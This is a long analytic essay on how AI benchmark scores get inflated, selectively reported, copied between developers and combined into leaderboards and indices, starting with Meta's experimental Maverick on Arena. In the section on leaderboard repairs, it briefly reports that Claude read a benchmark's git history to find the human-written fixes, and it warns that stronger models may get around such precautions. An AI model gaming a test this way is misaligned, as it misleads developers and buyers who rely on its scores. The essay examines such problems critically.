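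Arena tightened the rules in stages. A mid-2025 version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* required models on the leaderboard to be "generally available to the public", but didn't explicitly require the tested and released versions to be identical. By April 2026, Arena's written-assurance rule had added that requirement for early listings, and the release had to follow within two weeks of the score.

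The April 2026 policy also let a developer choose a system prompt for a public model on Arena. This left a smaller version of the same problem, because a prompt can change a model's tone and the length of its answers without retraining. Arena's later *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* no longer includes this permission.

### How large was the gap?

The released version ranked 32nd by 11 April. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* placed it below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The Decoder reported the same position the next day and warned that score differences between models were often marginal.

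A fall of 30 places sounds enormous, but a rank can't be converted into a win rate. That takes the released version's rating, and The Decoder's text gives only its rank. The model catalogue LM Market Cap lists an Arena rating of 1325 for the released Maverick, which is 92 points below 1417. By Arena's formula, the experimental version's expected win rate against the released one would be

1 / (1 + 10^(−92/400)) ≈ 0.63

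or about 63%. This is a rough figure, because 1325 isn't the first rating from April 2025, and ratings from different tables may not be comparable. Style control, for example, cut the experimental version's rating from 1417 to 1307. That is a drop of 110 points, yet the model lost only three places, presumably because the adjustment lowered its rivals' ratings too. If the real gap in April was 50 points, the expected win rate would be 57%, and if it was 150 points, 70%. At any gap in this range, voters would still have preferred the released version, or called a tie, in a good share of contests.

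Luck probably explains little of this, since picking the best of the 27 private variants that *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted would add only about 22 points by chance. Length and formatting don't seem to explain all of it, since controlling for them lowered the experimental version's rank by three places, while replacing it with the released version lowered Maverick's rank by 30. Tone may account for some of the rest. The two versions may also have differed in ways that neither Meta nor Arena has described.

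The released model's 32nd place was also an incomplete measure of its abilities. Maverick scored 49 on a composite index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which doesn't depend on people's votes. That put it ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and four points behind a version of DeepSeek's V3. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models the research group was tracking when Maverick was released. It did much worse on a test of understanding long stories. The Decoder reports that Maverick scored 28.1% at the greatest length, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer who wanted a model for long documents would have learned very little from either Arena result.

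Some of the independent scores were too low at first. Artificial Analysis had been marking multiple-choice answers wrong when a model wrote "The best answer is A". After it began to accept that wording, Maverick's index score rose from 49 to 50, and Scout's rose from 36 to 43.

### What people at Meta have said

Meta's first explanation made the high rating sound almost incidental. Its spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that the one that earned the rating was a chat-optimised version that "also performs well on LMArena".

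Meanwhile, a rumour had spread that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark test sets, which is known as contamination. Al-Dahle replied that this was "simply not true and we would never do that". Contamination is a separate issue from the Arena score, because Arena has no fixed set of questions to memorise. Even if the denial is true, 1417 is still the wrong score for the released model.

Al-Dahle blamed the models' uneven quality on hosting services that hadn't yet set them up properly. He was probably partly right, since Willison got "complete junk output" from Scout through one service and a short but sensible answer through another. But faulty hosting can't be the main reason for the difference on Arena, because Meta itself had said that the Arena entry was a different version.

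Mark Zuckerberg was more direct in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Willison (2025) excerpted on 1 May. He said it had been "relatively easy" for the team to tune a version of Maverick "that could be way at the top", and that the released version had "no tuning for that at all". He argued from this that benchmarks of this kind are easy to game and that Meta should pay more attention to what people value in its products. The argument is reasonable, but less than a month earlier Meta had put the Arena rating in the opening bullet points of its launch post.

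In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, admitted to the Financial Times that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used "different models for different benchmarks" to raise its scores, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He said Zuckerberg was "really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". The Decoder described LeCun's remarks as an admission that the published benchmarks were misleading.

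LeCun's use of the plural "benchmarks" suggests that Arena wasn't the only result affected. If Meta chose a different version for each test, the launch scores would describe a model that nobody could use, with the best abilities of several versions. LeCun doesn't say in the quoted remarks which other scores were involved or how much they gained, so the remarks can't be used to correct any of them. They also don't contradict Al-Dahle, since a team can pick a different model for each benchmark without training any of them on the answers.

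### Where the number is now

The correction spread quickly, often in stronger words than the facts supported. Gizmodo's headline was *Meta Cheated on AI Benchmarks*, and heise online's also said that Meta "cheats", although the heise article explained that no specific rule forbade customised versions. Neither headline mentioned that Meta had labelled the version as experimental. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* was more careful, reporting that Meta had openly used the label but that many users had still assumed the score belonged to the public release.

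The original claim from April 2025 is also still online. Meta's launch post includes the sentence about 1417 with no note about the released version's rank, and Beebom's article has no correction.

Later works tend to report the number more carefully. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions the second-place ranking and immediately adds that the model was a variation optimised for conversation. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey with nearly the same title as Meta's post, keeps the words "experimental chat" and classes the figure among "marketing-facing claims", to be read separately from the results in the model card. By May 2026, the blog post *If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying* (2026) had used the episode as a cautionary tale, calling this kind of tuning "benchmark cosplay". LM Market Cap's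 catalogue entry lists 1325 instead of 1417.

These pages are too few to show how common the uncorrected claim is. It is still unknown whether cloud providers' model catalogues, resellers or government announcements about Llama repeated the 1417 score, and whether any of them later removed it.

Finding the number on a page doesn't show that anyone chose Maverick because of it. The Verge wrote that developers "naturally look to benchmarks for guidance" when they select models, but named no developer who had picked Maverick for its Arena rating. The clearest sign of influence is Willison's remark about having been impressed, but in the same article, two days after the launch, Willison called the score "completely worthless to me".

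## What do model cards and launch posts leave out?

Meta qualified its claim for Maverick with one word, "experimental". Developers now publish far more detail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a launch post from September 2026, has 17 footnotes, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released the same week, runs to more than 200 pages. But a comparison table still gives only one figure for each model on each benchmark. Much of what a reader needs to interpret that figure is in a footnote or another document, and some of it is never published.

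### From many runs to one figure

The developer chooses the benchmark, the harness, the model's settings, the number of tries and the rivals before it publishes a table of scores. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 82.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 69.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. OpenAI says in a note at the end that it ran its own models at "xhigh" reasoning effort, which lets a model think at length before it acts, but it doesn't give a source for Claude's score.

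Anthropic had launched Opus 4.7 a week earlier and explained in a footnote to the launch post that it ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with thinking disabled, in a harness called Terminus-2, and averaged five attempts per task. If OpenAI copied Anthropic's figure, which seems likely, the row compares a model using extensive thinking with one that had thinking disabled.

Model cards and launch posts name the model and the benchmark in the results table, but they put the harness, the effort setting and the number of attempts in footnotes, if they report them at all. They usually omit the settings that the developer tried and rejected. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI discloses that each score is "the maximum at any effort", but not how many effort levels it compared.

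Reporting only a model's best score across effort levels is a small case of reporting the best of many tries. Suppose a model does equally well at five effort levels, solving about 74% of a 113-task benchmark. If each level is run once, the highest of the five scores will be up to 4.8 points too high on average. The error would be smaller if the developer averaged several runs at each level, or if the model's performance really differed between levels.

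### Which benchmarks make the launch post

The table at the top of the GPT-5.5 post has nine rows. Claude Opus 4.7 has a score in seven, and GPT-5.5 beats it in all seven. Several thousand words further down, OpenAI prints a much longer set of tables, where Opus 4.7 beats GPT-5.5 in eight rows. None of those eight is in the top table.

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) counted the benchmarks in launch announcements for 139 models released in 2025 by 11 American, European and Chinese developers. It found 231 benchmarks, of which 146 (63.2%) were highlighted by only one developer and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most common was AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, which appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The fifteenth most common appeared in only 16.0%.

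Developers also disagreed about what the benchmarks measured. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a coding benchmark, but only 53.7% of the announcements presented it that way. Others listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in launch announcements work more as "flexible narrative devices" that help tell a story of progress than as standard measurements. Their counts show that readers can rarely compare models from different developers, but not why a developer chose a particular test. Developers report different benchmarks partly for innocent reasons. The sample includes models that produce images, audio or video, which need their own tests, and 28.1% of the benchmarks were new in 2025, so other developers had little time to adopt them.

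The study covers a single year, so it can measure how widely developers share benchmarks but not how often they replace one with another. It also excludes model cards, which may well include benchmarks missing from the announcements.

Baack and colleagues also argue that criticism of a benchmark hardly affects its popularity. In July 2025 a review of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, found that published research contradicted about 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology answers. More than 60% of the launch announcements that cited the exam came after the review. Nearly half the year was still to come, so we would expect roughly this share if developers had ignored the review. A small effect is still possible.

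### Two warnings about memorisation

In a footnote to its launch post for Opus 4.7, Anthropic disclosed that its checks had flagged signs of memorisation in some problems from three versions of SWE-bench. It wrote that without those problems, the model's "margin of improvement over Opus 4.6 holds", but didn't give the number of flagged problems or the score without them.

That reassurance covers less than it seems to. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* gives the scores on SWE-bench Pro as 64.3% for Opus 4.7, 53.4% for Opus 4.6 and 57.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Suppose, purely for illustration, that both Claude models had memorised the same fifth of the benchmark and solved all of it. Their scores on the other four-fifths would be

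(64.3 − 20) / 0.8 ≈ 55.4% for Opus 4.7

(53.4 − 20) / 0.8 ≈ 41.8% for Opus 4.6

Opus 4.7's margin over Anthropic's older model would grow from 10.9 points to 13.6, so Anthropic's statement would be true. But Opus 4.7's score would fall by almost nine points, putting it behind GPT-5.4 if that model had memorised nothing and did equally well on all parts of the test. Anthropic's footnote covers the comparison with its own older model, though a buyer is more likely to care about the comparison with OpenAI's model.

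A week later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6% on the same benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It left the result out of the launch post's top table and put it in the longer coding table, with an asterisk warning of memorisation. Memorisation is a good reason to make a benchmark less prominent, but SWE-Bench Pro was also the only public coding benchmark in the post on which Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.5, and OpenAI had been recommending it to other developers since February.

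In the text between the two tables, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.5 had solved more of the tasks "than previous models", without naming a rival's model. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by 0.9 points, or about seven of the 731 public tasks. The standard deviation between single runs could be as high as 1.8 points, so the gain could easily be luck.

Later documents that report a benchmark score don't always repeat such warnings. In September 2026, Anthropic put SWE-bench Pro in the first row of its summary of Claude Fable 5.1's abilities, with a score of 81.2%. The card's section on SWE-bench doesn't mention memorisation, or that two months earlier OpenAI had judged more than a quarter of the tasks broken. For ArXivMath, a set of problems from recent research papers, Anthropic did warn that the papers might have been in the training data and that it hadn't checked.

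### How Muse Spark came to beat GPT-6

Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September 2026, in the same week as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks, Meta reported 75.4% and OpenAI 74.1%. MindStudio's *Meta Muse Spark 1.3* concluded that the score would put Meta's model above every other model released that week.

No developer had published that comparison. The table in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* compares the model with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and GPT-6 Astra came out later that week. OpenAI announced last and included Gemini 3.8 Flash in its table, but not Muse Spark. If it had included Muse Spark, GPT-6 Astra's 74.1% would not have been the highest score in the row. Meta's claim was fairly modest. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, called the model "very competitive with frontier models"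 in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026).

DeepSWE was also the only coding benchmark that Meta and OpenAI had in common. Both reported Terminal-Bench, but Meta used version 2.1 and OpenAI used 4.0. The case for Muse Spark over GPT-6 therefore rested on a lead of 1.3 percentage points on 113 tasks, or about one and a half tasks. Chance alone could change the score on a single run by as much as four points.

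Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared that week's launch tables and found very different scores for the same models. The table here shows some of those differences and adds figures from the developers' pages.

| Benchmark and model | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 | 26.9 | 26.9 | 50.3 |
| AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6 | 18.1 | 46.7 |
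| OSWorld 2.0 (partial credit), Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 70.2 | 68.3 |
| GDPval-AA v2, Claude Opus 5 | 1824 | Not listed | 1824 |
| GDPval-AA v2, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1711 | Not listed | 1710 |

On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, Muse Spark scored 49.6 in Meta's table and GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4 in OpenAI's. Merging the tables would give Muse Spark a misleading lead of eight points. Meta's figure for Opus 5 is almost twice OpenAI's, so the two companies can't have been reporting the same test under the same conditions. In its own company's table, Muse Spark was 0.7 points behind Opus 5, while GPT-6 Astra was 14.5 points ahead. These gaps aren't a safe way to rank the two models either, because OpenAI's 26.9 for Opus 5 looks like a copy of Anthropic's figure.

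The scoring rule can also change which model comes out ahead. Meta's table gives results under two scoring rules for OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. Opus 5 leads Muse Spark by 68.3 to 66.9 with partial credit, but trails it by 31.4 to 32.0 when only fully completed tasks count.

### Whose harness?

If a and h stand for the contributions of the model and the harness, the gap between two published scores is roughly

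S₁ − S₂ = (a₁ − a₂) + (h₁ − h₂) + noise

Readers want to know how much of a score difference comes from the model, but they see only the combined effect of the model and the harness, the software that runs it during the test. The harness can have a large effect. Anthropic changed its harness settings for CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 66.6 to 73.8. The web-automation company TinyFish reports that Claude Opus 4 scored 64.9% in one harness and 57.6% in another on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. A lead of 1.3 points on DeepSWE is very little evidence of a better model when harness effects can be about seven points.

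Larger gaps are harder to attribute to the harness. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic reports 55.8% for Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, its own coding tool, compared with 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's equivalent, the Codex CLI. The harness may account for some of the 18.5-point gap, but probably not most of it. Anthropic also found that this version of the benchmark was less sensitive to the harness than earlier ones.

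Running every model in the same harness would remove the second bracket only if the harness suited every model equally well. Willison quotes Meta as saying it "co-trained Muse Spark 1.2 with Muse Code", its own coding tool, so that the two would perform best together. A shared harness would put such a model at a disadvantage that its customers may never experience. Buyers learn more about the products when each model runs in its developer's own harness, as long as they know that the comparison is between products.

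Even a small difference in the harness can matter when comparing scores. FrontierCode, a set of 150 programming tasks, fails any solution that changes files outside the task. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra an extra instruction to avoid unrelated cleanup and unnecessary test files, and the model scored 64.5% on the extended version. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 63.6% without such an instruction. Anthropic had found that a similar one reduced stray edits, but chose to report scores "without changes to the official evaluation". OpenAI says in a footnote that its instruction resembles one Codex already uses, and that it didn't optimise the wording for the test. Both choices are defensible, but because the two companies chose differently, the 0.9-point gap doesn't show which model is better at the tasks.

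### Copying a rival's score

Developers commonly take rivals' scores from the rivals' own reports. Google DeepMind says in its evaluation notes for *Gemini 3 Deep Think* that figures for other companies' models are self-reported unless it notes otherwise. Anthropic generally takes rivals' scores from developers' published results or public leaderboards. This saves money and avoids the suspicion that a developer ran its competitor's model badly.

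It also carries one company's methods into another's table. Anthropic's 75.4% for Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 came from a version with modified tasks and grading, according to a footnote in the GPT-6 Astra post. OpenAI instead used a score measured under the official settings, on a subset of tasks that needs no internet access. Marie found that Google had copied the 75.4% directly from Anthropic's announcement. A reader who saw the figure in both companies' tables might think Google had confirmed it, but there was only one measurement. The GDPval-AA scores in the table above match for a similar reason, since Artificial Analysis runs that benchmark.

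An inflated score can gain credibility when another developer copies it. The score makes that developer's own model look worse by comparison, so readers have little reason to suspect it.

Copied scores also go out of date separately from the originals. Marie reported on 5 September that OpenAI's Terminal-Bench 4.0 row repeated Anthropic's scores for four models. OpenAI's page now gives different scores for two of them, Fable 5 and Opus 5, with no footnote about a change. When a developer reruns its own older models and corrects their scores, its newer model can look worse by comparison. Anthropic raised Opus 4.6's CyberGym score from 66.6 to 73.8, which put it slightly ahead of the newer Opus 4.7, which OpenAI lists at 73.1. Against the old score, Opus 4.7 would have seemed to gain 6.5 points.

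A developer that tests a rival's model itself may get a different score from the one the rival published. OpenAI tested Claude models on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, using GPT-5.4 as the grader and adjusting for answer length. Fable 5.1 scored 58.1%, compared with 62.1% in Anthropic's card. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4%, so its lead was 5.3 points using OpenAI's score for Fable 5.1 and 1.3 points using Anthropic's.

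Two columns in the GPT-6 Astra post also raise the Maverick problem. OpenAI's ExploitGym scores for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 come from the Mythos versions, which have the same trained parameters but fewer safeguards and are open only to approved users. OpenAI explains this in the last of the post's 17 footnotes. It also ran GPT-6 Astra on that test without its production safeguards, as it states in the main text. Testing with fewer safeguards makes sense for judging how dangerous a model could be, but the scores don't describe what an ordinary customer can use.

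### Tests that outsiders can't run

The GPT-5.5 post includes Expert-SWE, an internal benchmark of programming tasks that OpenAI estimates would take a person a median of 20 hours. GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* points out that OpenAI gives no scores for other companies' models. OpenAI also doesn't give the number of tasks or the grading rule. The 4.6-point gain would be about two more tasks solved on a benchmark of 50, or 23 more on a benchmark of 500.

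Developers often test their models on benchmarks they made themselves. Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks that a developer had fully or partly created and used on its own models, though many were public. Eight rows in the GPT-6 Astra tables are labeled "internal".

A developer can bias a private test without meaning to. In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI describes safety tests "built around cases in which our existing models were not yet giving ideal responses". Building tests this way is sensible for finding room for improvement, but it will favour a new model that fails just as often overall, on different questions. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

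Developers' models don't always come first on their own private tests. Meta's table includes its internal instruction-following test, on which Muse Spark 1.3 scored 57.8, behind both GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.

Keeping a test private also protects it from accidental contamination, though the developer still has to keep the tasks away from its own training teams, and outsiders can't verify that it does. OpenAI cited accidental contamination as a reason for building a new, private version of ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the public benchmark and 39.0% on the new one, which uses 20 flaws from the previous three months. The drop doesn't measure contamination, because the new tasks may be harder and OpenAI says some may be impossible. Still, readers would have only the perfect score if OpenAI hadn't built the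 private test.

Developers can also fairly point out that a footnote is a disclosure. Most of the mismatches described here are visible only because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta wrote them down. But people can copy a table without its notes. On the new ExploitBench, OpenAI's table lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 5.5%, which makes GPT-6 Astra about seven times as successful. According to footnote 14, a limit on the number of turns had lowered the older model's score, and it scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits, which would make the new model a little over three times as successful.

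## What do leaderboards and composite indices do with a bad score?

A leaderboard's operator can copy a developer's score, rerun the benchmark on the model, or combine scores from several benchmarks into one index. Copying passes an inflated score on unchanged. A rerun may remove the inflation, depending on its cause, and combining the score with others reduces its effect. Some well-known sites do two or three of these at once, so readers have to find out where each number came from.

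### Who copies and who measures

RankedAGI, a small comparison site, copies scores by hand from developers' launch posts, videos and posts on X, and from benchmark creators' sites, according to its *Data Sources & Methodology*. Its operators accurately call these primary sources, but the primary source for a self-reported score is the developer.

Hugging Face, the website for sharing models, shows copied scores alongside measured ones. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) describes a feature that automatically collects scores from model pages and shows them on the benchmark's page. Anyone can submit a score for any model. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, a "verified" badge means that the test ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with standard software, and a "community" badge means that an outsider submitted the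 score and the model's owner hasn't accepted it.

Hugging Face says the model's owner can also remove a disputed community score by closing the submission. A developer could therefore remove an outsider's rerun that scored lower than the developer's own figure. But the benchmark's maintainers can hide a model if they dispute its reported results.

Arena, Artificial Analysis and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, take their own measurements. Arena uses visitors' votes, so developers can't simply send it a score, though they could test many variants there privately. Artificial Analysis commits to testing all models under identical conditions in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Two older leaderboards worked in a similar way. According to *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Sayed and Schuldt, 2025), the Open LLM Leaderboard gave every model the same questions in the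 same order, and Stanford researchers choose and test the models for HELM.

CAIS publishes its own results beside the developers', which shows how much a rerun can change a score. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, CAIS ran every model in the same simple harness, Terminus-2. It also ran OpenAI's models in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, to check its setup against the published scores.

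| Model | Developer's score | CAIS, in Codex | CAIS, in Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 54.7% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 50.7% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4% | 52.1% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | Not listed | 56.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | Not listed | 51.4% |

GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points in the developers' figures but trails it by 6.2 in the shared harness. This reversal doesn't show that OpenAI's score was inflated. GPT-5.4 lost 7.2 points, and 4.2 of those came from moving it out of Codex, where many customers would use the model. The other 3.0 could be chance, because two single runs on 731 tasks can easily differ by that much.

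Epoch AI, a research group, runs some benchmarks itself and takes results for others from official leaderboards, relying on their maintainers to verify the scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Anthropic claimed 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs, give or take three points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different test settings but can't identify them, because those who run benchmarks often don't publish their prompts.

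Epoch AI combines benchmark scores into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks: 13 that Epoch AI runs itself, 32 from outside leaderboards and 14 with scores that developers reported. Most of those 14, such as MMLU, are old, so self-reported scores probably affect the index's figures more for older models. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only their best results, but says that results from its own runs and independent leaderboards appear whatever the outcome, which limits the bias without removing it.

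### Fifteen points on one test in ten

The simplest composite index is an average. If k benchmarks count equally and a model's score on one of them is too high by e points, the index is too high by e/k. For example, a 15-point error on one of ten benchmarks raises the index by 1.5 points.

If a model gains 15 points on one test, its average across ten tests rises by 1.5 points. That can change the order of models less than 1.5 points apart, and the leading models often are. Version 4.0 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index averaged ten benchmarks. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports scores of 51 for GPT-5.2, 49 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 48 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Nobody has suggested that any of these scores was inflated, but another 15 points on a single test would have raised Gemini to about 49.5 and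 probably put it in second place.

If the weights differ, an error in one score moves the index by the error times that test's weight. The current version, 5.0.1, has nine tests with weights from 5% to 15%. A 15-point error would add 2.25 points to the index if it were on FrontierCode 2.0 (15% weight), but only 0.75 if it were on AutomationBench (5%). A developer that trains a model to suit one style of test, or uses a generous harness throughout, may raise several scores together. In an index of ten equally weighted tests, 15 extra points on each of four tests would add six points.

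Epoch AI doesn't take an average. Epoch AI's *Methodology* borrows a method from educational testing, which can compare students who sat different exams. A model with capability C should score, on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α,

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The software estimates C, D and α for all models and benchmarks together. A steep slope means that scores rise quickly with capability, so the benchmark separates models of similar strength well.

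Suppose a model that should score 50% gets 65%. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles to which Epoch AI assigns a slope of 0.21, the higher score implies 2.9 more points of capability. On WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, it implies 7.7 more. A gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index began. These shifts would apply if the model had no other scores. In practice, its other results limit the increase, and the method gives less weight to benchmarks that separate models poorly.

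Because the software fits all the scores together, one inflated score can also affect other models. If one model does surprisingly well on a benchmark, the software rates that benchmark as slightly easier and gives rival models slightly less credit for their scores on it.

Epoch AI keeps a model's highest score on each benchmark across settings such as thinking effort and hosting company. This is a reasonable way to find the most a model can do, and it discards results from a faulty host. But it also favors lucky runs, which can inflate the score.

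The second rule corrects for faulty questions. An early version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of the problems in its easier tiers, so the highest score a model could properly earn was 57%. Epoch AI rescales that maximum to 100%, which turns a raw 40% into about 70%. The correction assumes that no model gets credit for a broken question. That assumption would fail on SWE-Bench Pro, where the best model passed 80.3% of the tasks even though five software developers judged 34.1% of them broken. The same rescaling would give that model a score of 122%.

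### Why five copies are not five measurements

Readers may trust a score more when they find it on five sites, but whether they should depends on how each site got it.

Say that each of k figures equals the true value plus an error with variance s², and that any two errors have correlation r. The variance of their average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by k²:

(k·s² + k(k − 1)·r·s²) / k² = s²(r + (1 − r)/k)

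If the errors are independent, r is zero and the variance of the average is s²/k, so adding figures improves the estimate, but if the figures are copies, r is one and the variance stays at s². For example, if each figure has a typical error of three points, averaging five independent measurements reduces the error to 1.3 points, while averaging five copies leaves it at three.

Most real cases fall between these extremes. Reruns of a benchmark differ in random variation and often in harness, but they share the same tasks, faulty tests and memorised answers. If the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.5, the average of five reruns has a typical error of 2.3 points. Even averaging a thousand would be no more accurate than averaging two independent measurements, because the variance can't fall below half that of a single run.

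Averaging copied scores with reruns can make the average less accurate. Suppose a developer reports 80%, four sites copy it, and a fifth reruns the model and gets 70%. The average across the five sites is 78%, although there have been only two measurements. If the developer's harness inflated its score, the average stays close to the inflated score because the four copies outweigh the one rerun.

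Researchers combine leaderboards in this way too. To test a ranking of AI agents against outside evidence, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) averaged SWE-bench Verified scores from three sites: the benchmark's own, Vals AI and LLM Stats. The average is more reliable than a single site's score only to the extent that each site tested the models itself. A second, more detailed analysis in the paper kept the three sources separate, which is safer.

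People copy index totals as well as single scores. Raschka says in *AA Intelligence Index*, a page that compares models' strengths, that the total always comes directly from Artificial Analysis. Clear labelling like this, unlike a bare number in a table, lets a reader recognise the same measurement in two places.

### Sites that repair or drop a test

A leaderboard operator that reruns models can also repair the test first. Programmers usually keep a project's code in Git, a program that records every change. If the Git history supplied with a SWE-bench task extends past the date of the bug report, it may contain the human-written fix, and a model that can run commands can look it up.

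Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* says Epoch deletes all history after the bug report and cuts off network access. It also omits 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its computers. Omitting them could change a score by up to 3.2 points, but the difference for GPT-5 mini was 0.1. CAIS similarly hid the history and blocked GitHub for SWE-Bench Pro, but warned that stronger models might find other ways around these precautions.

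These repairs stop a model from looking up an answer during the test, but they can't undo the effect of answers in its training data. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" but still includes it among the 59 benchmarks in its index. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the tasks had errors. OpenAI later found 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the total, though the two may have defined errors differently.

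Artificial Analysis went further and, in mid-June 2026, replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its Coding Agent Index, some weeks before OpenAI withdrew its own recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. In May, VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* had reported an audit by Datacurve, which makes DeepSWE. The audit found that SWE-Bench Pro came with each project's full history, including the fix, and that Claude had been reading it. Datacurve had a competing product to promote, but CAIS describes the same loophole.

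The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that GPT-5.5 in Codex rose from 65 points to 76 when Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding agent index. That put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarks de agentes de programación* describes the new index as an equal-weight average of three benchmarks. If the old index was too, and the other two scores stayed the same, the 11-point rise means that GPT-5.5 scored 33 points higher on DeepSWE than on SWE-Bench Pro. It had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, so its DeepSWE score would be about 64.

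Those 11 points don't measure how much inflation Artificial Analysis removed, because GPT-5.5's score on the old test had been unusually low and DeepSWE contains different tasks, which may suit the model better. The 31 is also puzzling, because OpenAI had reported 58.6% for GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. Artificial Analysis presumably used a harder selection of tasks or a very different setup. The episode does show how much an index can depend on the choice of one benchmark.

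The operator of an index can therefore filter out bad scores by dropping benchmarks, but these changes make old totals hard to use. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, the index had also dropped DeepSWE by version 2.1. A total of 76 from June and a total of 76 today come from different tests under the same name, and readers can't tell which tests were used if someone copies the number without its version.

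### Can the ranking be right when the scores are wrong?

The best defence of leaderboards is that most people use them to compare models, and a comparison can be correct even when the scores contain errors. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, makes this case in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. He argues that scores rarely carry over from one dataset to another but the ranking of models often does, and that these rankings are benchmarks' "primary scientific export".

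The classic evidence comes from Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that programs compete to label, and by 2019 researchers had been tuning their programs on the same test images for almost a decade. Recht and colleagues built a new test of 10,000 images. They took photographs from the same website and period, and gave paid labellers the original instructions. Every program did worse, by 11 to 14 percentage points. The new accuracy followed the old one closely:

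new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A program that had scored 80% would now score about 68.6%, and one that had scored 75% about 63.1%, so the gap between them grows from 5 points to about 5.5. If years of tuning had inflated the newest programs' scores most, their lead should have shrunk. The ranking changed a little at the top, where the leading program fell to third and the fourth rose to first, but their original scores had differed by only 0.4 points.

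A simple inequality shows when the defence works. Let model 1 have true ability a₁ and inflation b₁, and let model 2 have a₂ and b₂, with a₁ greater than a₂. The leaderboard has them in the right order as long as

a₁ − a₂ > b₂ − b₁

Inflation that affects two models equally does not change their order. If the models can solve 68% and 60% of a benchmark and each has memorised a quarter of it, they score 76% and 70%, so the better one stays ahead. If only the weaker model has memorised that quarter, the order reverses, as in the earlier example of 70% against 68%. The argument therefore does not hold when one developer's score is inflated and its rivals' are not, as with the version of Maverick that Meta sent to Arena.

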